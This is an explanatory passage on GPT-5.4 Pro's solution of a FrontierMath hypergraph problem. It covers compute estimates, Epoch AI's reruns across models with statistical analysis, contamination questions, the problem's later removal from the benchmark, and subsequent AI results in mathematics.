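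A journal would normally send the paper to at least one referee who had no part in the problem. Referees often ask for clearer arguments and for missing references to earlier work. The search for earlier work matters more here, because Lean can't check whether someone in another field has already found the same construction. For now, readers can find the full argument in the report that GPT-5.4 Pro wrote at the end of the conversation, or in the paper that Math Inc. includes with its Lean code.

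## How much computing did it take, and could other models do it?

Nobody seems to have published the running time, cost or number of tokens (words and word fragments) for GPT-5.4 Pro's solution. The transcript that Epoch AI released contains the messages but not how long the model took to reply to each one.

The best clue to how much computing the proof took is the same model's time on a different problem, Erdős problem #1196. Price gave it that problem a month later, and it took about 80 minutes to find a solution and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder. The hypergraph problem may have taken much more or much less. The model solved the full problem in its first reply, so a total for the whole conversation would overstate the work that the solution took.

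The price the users paid wouldn't be a good measure of the computing either. thezvi called GPT-5.4 Pro "by far the most expensive thing out there" and advised readers to use it through a subscription. Barreto and Price had been given subscriptions, so the conversation probably cost them nothing extra.

The solution didn't need the month of supercomputer time that Epoch AI had warned about. The first reply required fewer than a hundred checks on each of about a dozen small frames, plus one comparison for each n from 15 to 59. A laptop can finish all these calculations in a moment. The model may have run searches that the transcript doesn't show, but only on the scale that a ChatGPT conversation allows.

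### Where does the figure of 250,000 tokens come from?

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used around 250k tokens when it solved the problem in Epoch AI's own tests, after GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved it. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) mistakenly presents this number as part of GPT-5.4 Pro's result and calls it a lot of computing for one construction.

The source appears to be a Hacker News commenter who wrote that "it looks like Opus 4.6 consumed around 250k tokens". AI Beat refers to the same discussion, so it probably took the number from there and attributed it to the wrong model. Epoch AI's description of the Opus runs gives no token count. The figure is therefore one reader's estimate for one run, and it's unclear whether it includes text the model read as well as text it wrote.

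If Opus wrote all 250,000 tokens at the 47 tokens per second that thezvi quotes for it, the run took about an hour and a half. That is close to the 80 minutes for #1196, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

The commenter was joking that a tricky code rewrite that day, which had used about half as many tokens, must be half as hard as an open problem in mathematics. Others replied that models also use tokens going round in circles and copying out long files. Token use also depends on the instructions. Another commenter, who had compared the Opus run with the GPT-5.4 Pro conversation, noted that Opus had been asked to test and verify many things, so 250,000 tokens isn't a good guess for GPT-5.4 Pro either.

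Larger budgets became normal later in 2026. In its benchmark of Erdős problems, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. In August, the software developer Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical results, and noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

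Some readers on Hacker News argued about whether the hypergraph result was worth its cost. One compared it with the "trillions of dollars" spent on AI and guessed that a few PhD students could have found it in a year. Another replied that the students would have cost far more than running the model. The trillions cover the whole industry, including everything else the models do. The reply is very likely right about the cost of one more solution, since even $2,000 is well below an expert's salary for the one to three months that Brian had estimated.

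### What happened in Epoch AI's first tests?

For the pilot, Epoch AI simply typed its prompts into the web apps for GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Neither model solved the full hypergraph problem. GPT-5.2 Pro also failed the warm-up, although the models could generally do the warm-ups for other problems. Across the benchmark, the models sometimes tried numerical optimisation where a new concept was probably necessary, and sometimes gave up after recognising that a problem was open.

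This method had produced a good result before. In January, when its automated system kept timing out, Epoch AI also ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the older benchmark's hardest tier. The model scored 31 percent, beating the previous record of 19 percent, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. But Epoch AI expected open problems to need much longer attempts, and it was building a scaffold for them, which is software that gives a model tools, a token budget and a way to submit answers.

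Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI tested it on the open problems, and the model solved none. It made some new observations on one problem, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and considered them relatively uninteresting. Epoch AI didn't name that problem, list the problems it tested, or describe the setup.

The hypergraph problem was probably among them, since Epoch AI said it had evaluated the model on the benchmark and mentioned no exceptions. An archived Epoch AI table shows only the model's later success. But the table has just one row for each model and version of the task, so the success may have replaced an earlier failure. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts in June 2026.

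If GPT-5.4 Pro did fail on this problem, then within days two outsiders got from it what a professional evaluation had missed. Researchers call this a gap in elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability through the choice of prompts, tools and number of attempts. Several differences could explain it:

- Epoch AI may have used the single challenge, which the construction in GPT-5.4 Pro's first reply would have failed.
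- The model may have searched the internet, found that the problem was open and given up. Barreto and Price's prompt told it not to search.
- The model may have had less time or fewer tools than in ChatGPT.
- Epoch AI may have been unlucky.

A single failed attempt could just be bad luck, since a model that solves a problem half the time will also fail half the time. Repeated attempts can make a difference. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 (xhigh), the standard version of the model on a very high reasoning setting, ten more times on the hardest tier of the older benchmark, and in one of those runs it solved a problem that no model had solved before.

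Low success rates are common on open problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in which one or two percent of attempts succeeded. Epoch AI's benchmark had about 15 problems in early March. At the database's success rate, one attempt at each problem would solve none of them at least about three-quarters of the time. A large number of enthusiasts can make many more attempts.

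### Which other models solved it?

After Barreto and Price's success, Epoch AI finished its scaffold and ran other models on the problem four times each. Epoch AI reported the number of successful attempts, and the last column, added here, gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each model's true success rate.

| Model | Company | Solved, out of 4 | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
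| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 2 | 7% to 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 2 | 7% to 93% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | Anthropic | 1 | 1% to 81% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 0 | 0% to 60% |
| Opus 4.5 (max) | Anthropic | 0 | 0% to 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 0 | 0% to 60% |

Epoch AI wanted to find the first model able to solve the problem, so it also tested the three models that failed. It would have included Gemini 3 Pro, but Google had already withdrawn it.

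The standard GPT-5.4 was enough to solve the problem, so the expensive Pro version wasn't necessary. OpenAI's newest model wasn't necessary either. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were already in use when GPT-5.4 came out, so someone could perhaps have obtained a solution from one of them earlier. Epoch AI did not report a success rate for GPT-5.4 Pro.

The other models' successes also cover less than GPT-5.4 Pro did in its conversation. Epoch AI didn't check whether those models could prove the general result, and the reruns don't show whether they could reach the constant Brian and Larson conjectured.

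### What did the scaffold provide?

Epoch AI hasn't fully described the settings it used in March. In July, it said that its scaffold included Python, a command line and web search. Each attempt had a budget of one million output tokens, and models could "compact as necessary", which normally means replacing earlier work with a summary when it no longer fits in the model's memory. Epoch AI made four attempts per problem, as it had in March, but the other settings may have changed.

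One Hacker News reader wondered how the scaffold kept updating the model on its token use, which suggests that the March version already had some kind of budget. The same reader asked about a solution file mentioned in the prompt. Epoch AI's current prompt refers to an example file, `solution_example.py`, which presumably just shows the answer format.

Python is especially useful for this problem because a model can write a program that builds hypergraphs, test the results exactly for n from 15 to 20 within seconds, and try again if they fail. The reader who compared the Opus run with the original conversation said that Opus tried many different approaches. A million tokens leaves room for many such attempts. At the speeds thezvi quotes, Gemini 3.1 Pro would take about two and a half hours to write that many tokens and Opus 4.6 about six, not counting the time the tools need.

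The scaffold may therefore have contributed as much as the improvements in the models. The three older models failed with the same scaffold, so it wasn't enough by itself. But Epoch AI didn't run the newer models without it, so its effect on their results is unknown.

### How much can four attempts show?

Four attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate with any precision. Opus 4.6's single success would be unsurprising if its true rate were 5 percent or 70 percent. The ranges of plausible rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are even wider, and all three ranges overlap with those for the models that failed. The table is therefore not enough to rank the successful models, and two successes against one is no reason to think that Opus 4.6 was worse at this problem.

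Pooling the attempts gives a clearer comparison, with 5 successes in 12 for the newer models and 0 in 12 for the older ones. Suppose there were no real difference, so that the five successes fell at random among the 24 attempts. The chance that all five would land on the newer models is

C(12, 5) / C(24, 5) = 792 / 42,504 ≈ 1.9%.

Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to 3.7 percent. That is modest evidence of a real difference.

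The evidence that newer models do better is weaker if one counts models instead of attempts, which is arguably fairer because four runs of one model have a lot in common. Three of the six models succeeded at least once, and if newer models were no better, the chance that these would be the three newer ones would be 1 in 20. Comparing models from the same company gives almost no evidence. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were equally good, both of the successes in their eight attempts would be GPT-5.4's about 21 percent of the time. The two Opus models had one success in eight attempts, and if they were equally good, it would come from the newer one 50 percent of the time.

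It's still likely that the newer models were better at the problem, because newer models had been improving at mathematics generally. But the reruns can't show that the older ones were incapable of solving it. If each older model had a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, twelve failures in a row would happen more than half the time, and fifty attempts would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one solution. Epoch AI was looking for the first model able to solve the problem, and which model that is depends a good deal on how many attempts each one gets.

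### Was the answer in the training data?

On Hacker News, one reader found it suspicious that three companies' models could all solve a problem that had seemed out of reach three months earlier. The reader suggested that the companies might be training on each other's models, or that someone paid to write training data might have solved a similar problem and the answer had reached all three companies. Another reader wondered whether an AI company might secretly pay mathematicians to solve such problems so that its model could appear to solve them later.

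Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were already finished when GPT-5.4 Pro's solution appeared, so they can't have learned it in training. GPT-5.4 came out at the same time as the Pro version.

The models could have found the solution online during the test, however, if the scaffold already had web search and the runs took place between 13 March, when Math Inc. released its Lean package, and 23 March, when Epoch AI reported the reruns. The older models' failures make this less likely, since they could have found it just as easily, but only the records of the runs could show whether it happened. Epoch AI said in its announcement that the problem page included the other models' solutions.

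Brian knew of no older published solution, and the earlier models would also have had access to one. A secret solution is harder to rule out, because a company could have added it only to its newest model. But somebody would have had to solve a problem that Brian and Larson had failed to solve, give up the credit, and pass the answer to three competing companies. OpenAI's access to Epoch AI's verifiers doesn't explain the pattern either, because neither Google nor Anthropic had bought access.

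The conversation doesn't look much like GPT-5.4 Pro reciting a finished solution. Its first reply had a small constant and an irregular set of frames for the remainders, and the simple general rule came two replies later. A recited solution would more likely start with the general rule, though a solver hired only to meet Epoch AI's conditions might also have stopped at the small constant.

A more ordinary explanation is that the companies train their models in similar ways. One commenter replied that an industry sells AI companies practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives an automatic score. Mathematics and programming suit this training well because a computer can check many of the answers. Models from different companies could therefore acquire the same skills at about the same time without seeing the same solution. The hypergraph problem was also one of the easier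 ones in the set by Brian's estimates, so it's not surprising that several models solved it at around the same time.

The models had learned relevant mathematics from human work, including the standard identities that the proof uses. But Epoch AI had said in advance that adapting known results in new ways would need no caveat, because much mathematical research works that way.

Testing today's models on the problem would no longer settle whether they could solve it independently. The hypergraph solution has been online since March 2026, so a newer model may have seen it in training. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that such contamination "will become an issue over time" for public benchmarks.

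## How much did the result matter, and why was the problem later removed?

On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, four months after announcing it as the first problem in the set that AI had solved. Epoch AI wrote on the problem's page that the problem fell below the minimum notability it wanted for the benchmark, "regardless of the content of the AI solution", and added in the changelog that it had come to this view "in hindsight".

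Although Epoch AI removed the problem, it reported no error in the proof, and the problem's page still has Will Brian's confirmation and the label "Solved (AI)". The page also keeps the grade "Moderately interesting", the lowest in the benchmark, although Epoch AI now places the problem below that grade.

The problem would have stopped serving as a test anyway. Epoch AI retires every problem once someone solves it, since a later model might repeat the published answer. But removal, unlike retirement, apparently means that the solution doesn't count as an AI success. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published on the day of the removal, reported that AI had solved three of the benchmark's 50 problems, presumably not counting this one.

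### Why did the problem fall short?

In the pilot, Brian graded his own problem. For the relaunch in July, the mathematicians Daniel Litt, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, reviewed the submissions. The hypergraph problem failed at least one of the new conditions for the lowest grade, but Epoch AI hasn't said which.

Epoch AI now required problems to be at least ten years old, which was enough to disqualify this one, since Brian and Larson posed it in 2019. It's also doubtful that the problem met the requirement that two independent teams had worked on it, because almost everyone known to have taken an interest in it was Brian's coauthor, student or correspondent. Jacob Page wrote his thesis under Brian, and Lauren Ostrea was an undergraduate at Brian's university. In his document for Epoch AI, Brian named two other interested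 mathematicians. Jörg Brendle had worked on ideas close to H(n), but he had also written an earlier paper with Brian, and Tristan van der Vlugt had corresponded with Brian about these questions. The problem probably met the remaining condition, a connection to broader questions, because it came out of work on infinite series.

Brian chose the lowest grade in the pilot for his problem, and Epoch AI raised the minimum afterwards, so none of this means that he had overrated it.

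Most of the other pilot problems stayed. The changelog and launch post account for 16 pilot problems, 14 from the start and two added in February. Epoch AI removed one in March and three in July, including the Ramsey problem, which leaves 12 in the relaunched set alongside 38 new ones. The other two removed in July had unreliable verifiers. One of them, about knots, had been the launch post's example of a breakthrough, so the July removals weren't limited to minor problems.

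### Did Epoch AI move the goalposts?

In its launch post, Epoch AI called the benchmark "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. It wanted to record what mathematicians thought of each problem before any model solved it, partly to avoid later complaints that the standards had changed. Dropping a solved problem because it wasn't notable enough comes close to what Epoch AI had hoped to avoid.

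The changelog gives some further grounds for concern, because AI had already produced solutions to both problems that Epoch AI removed for lack of significance, this one and the one in March. It lists no unsolved problem that Epoch AI removed for that reason. The solutions may have made the questions look easier. But Epoch AI also has to decide whether to count a solution, which draws attention to a weak question that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

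Epoch AI says the solution's content played no part in the removal. This is plausible, because a problem from 2019 fails the ten-year rule whether or not anyone has solved it. However, Epoch AI published that rule after seeing the solution. It could have kept the problem in its count and applied the new standard only to later additions, though the count would then have mixed two standards.

When Epoch AI is unsure between two grades, it now assigns the lower one. It explained that downgrading a problem after someone had solved it "would be disappointing".

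### How significant was the result?

The result was a fairly small mathematical advance. Before the problem was solved, Brian rated it as one that few mathematicians knew well and that an expert might solve within a few months, according to Epoch AI's archived page. The new lower bound also gives no new guarantee about infinite series.

In comments Epoch AI published for the relaunch, Bloom suggested looking past the score and asking whether an AI's methods are new, whether they solve other problems, and whether they change how mathematicians understand an area. The hypergraph proof is moderately novel. It builds on Brian and Larson's ideas, but the frames seem to be new. The proof also improves understanding of H(n) by showing that the upper bound has the right leading term. Nobody seems to have used the frames on another problem yet.

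The result was stronger as evidence of what AI could do. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. By contrast, two specialists had tried several times to find the growth of H(n) and failed. Epoch AI had also published the problem and Brian's ratings before a model solved it, so nobody could have chosen the problem afterwards to make the result look more impressive.

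GPT-5.4 Pro also did more than beat a record. Litt warned in July that when a problem asks only for a better record, people have to judge afterwards whether the model did something new or just scaled up existing ideas. The model's first reply, an improvement by a factor of 57/56, might have left room for such doubts, but it went on to match the leading term of the upper bound, so nobody can improve that constant again. It is still unknown whether the difference between H(n) and n ln n grows only in proportion to n.

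Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialty journal and fairly likely to lead to more mathematics. In its March announcement, Epoch AI wrote that his plan to publish, possibly with follow-on work, "matches his prospective assessment". This compared his forecast with a plan, and the planned paper had still not appeared by late November. His expectation of new mathematics remains unconfirmed, because the only later work that clearly builds on the construction, Math Inc.'s Lean project *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, concerns the same function H(n).

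### What did the same model do in April?

The solution to Erdős problem #1196, which Price got from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt a month after the hypergraph result, quickly led to more mathematics. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. A set's score is the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in the set, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if every number in the set is large, the score can be at most slightly more than 1. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had proved the best previous upper limit, about 1.399.

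The new method uses random chains of numbers. In one version, a chain starts at 1 and each later number is the previous one multiplied by a random factor, so each number divides all the later ones. A primitive set can therefore contain at most one number from any chain, so the probabilities that the chain contains each member of the set add up to at most 1. With the right choice of random factors, the chain contains a large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). The score of a primitive set of large numbers is then at most about 1, as Erdős had conjectured.

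The weights for choosing the factors come from the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. The mathematician Terence Tao told Scientific American that people who had worked on the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) later used the method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* to prove another conjecture from 1966 and a corrected version of a conjecture by Banks and Martin. They also used it to give a shorter proof of a theorem that Lichtman first proved in 2022. The eight authors, who include Price, Lichtman and Tao, credit autonomous runs of GPT-5.4 Pro with the initial proofs of both 1966 conjectures, while people contributed more to some of the other results. Barreto himself found a formula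 for one of the weights, independently of another mathematician.

The paper appeared in May, about a month after the model's proof. By Bloom's test of whether a method solves other problems, #1196 is clearly the more important of the two results, although the same two people prompted the same model for both.

Alexeev and colleagues describe an example in which their method recovers David Lubell's argument about families of sets. The probabilities in that example resemble the weights in the hypergraph proof's Lubell frames.

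### How did the standard change?

In January, Epoch AI wrote that if AI solved any problem in the pilot, "it will be a meaningful advance in the frontier of human knowledge". By July, it was looking for much more, because AI had solved a famous problem. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians had written papers on the conjecture.

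In its overview of the relaunched benchmark, Epoch AI cited this result as proof that AI could make highly significant contributions to mathematics. It then asked how common such results were, and whether AI could develop new theory instead of applying known techniques. The hypergraph proof had helped answer the earlier question of whether AI could solve research problems at all.

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark on 1 September to show how common they were. Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal, whereas Brian had expected a solution to his problem to merit only a standard specialty journal. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved just three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

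Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent, and the other four models solved none. Each successful attempt cost less than $250, but with the failures included, the cost per solution was roughly $10,000. Epoch AI then spent much more on further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, which solved three more problems. These attempts brought Epoch AI's total compute spending on the problems to over $220,000.

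One of these was problem #1, from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which all subsets have different sums. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

| Solutions counted | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each at $300 | 2 |
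| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts by September | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October | 17 |

In September, Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon". The figure of 17 on its benchmark page shows how quickly this changed. Many of the additional solutions came from one set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced these results.

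Leech and colleagues counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. The model solved 63 percent of the 372 completely and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly priced at between $100 and $1,000. A hobbyist with a subscription could have used a similar amount of computing in March, but with a much weaker model.

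Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it. In July, Romik predicted at least one "genuinely dramatic" AI result within a year, but thought that breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly involve counterexamples or rare objects. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples. On 20 November, less than eight months after Epoch AI announced the hypergraph solution, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, as djbinder recounted in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).
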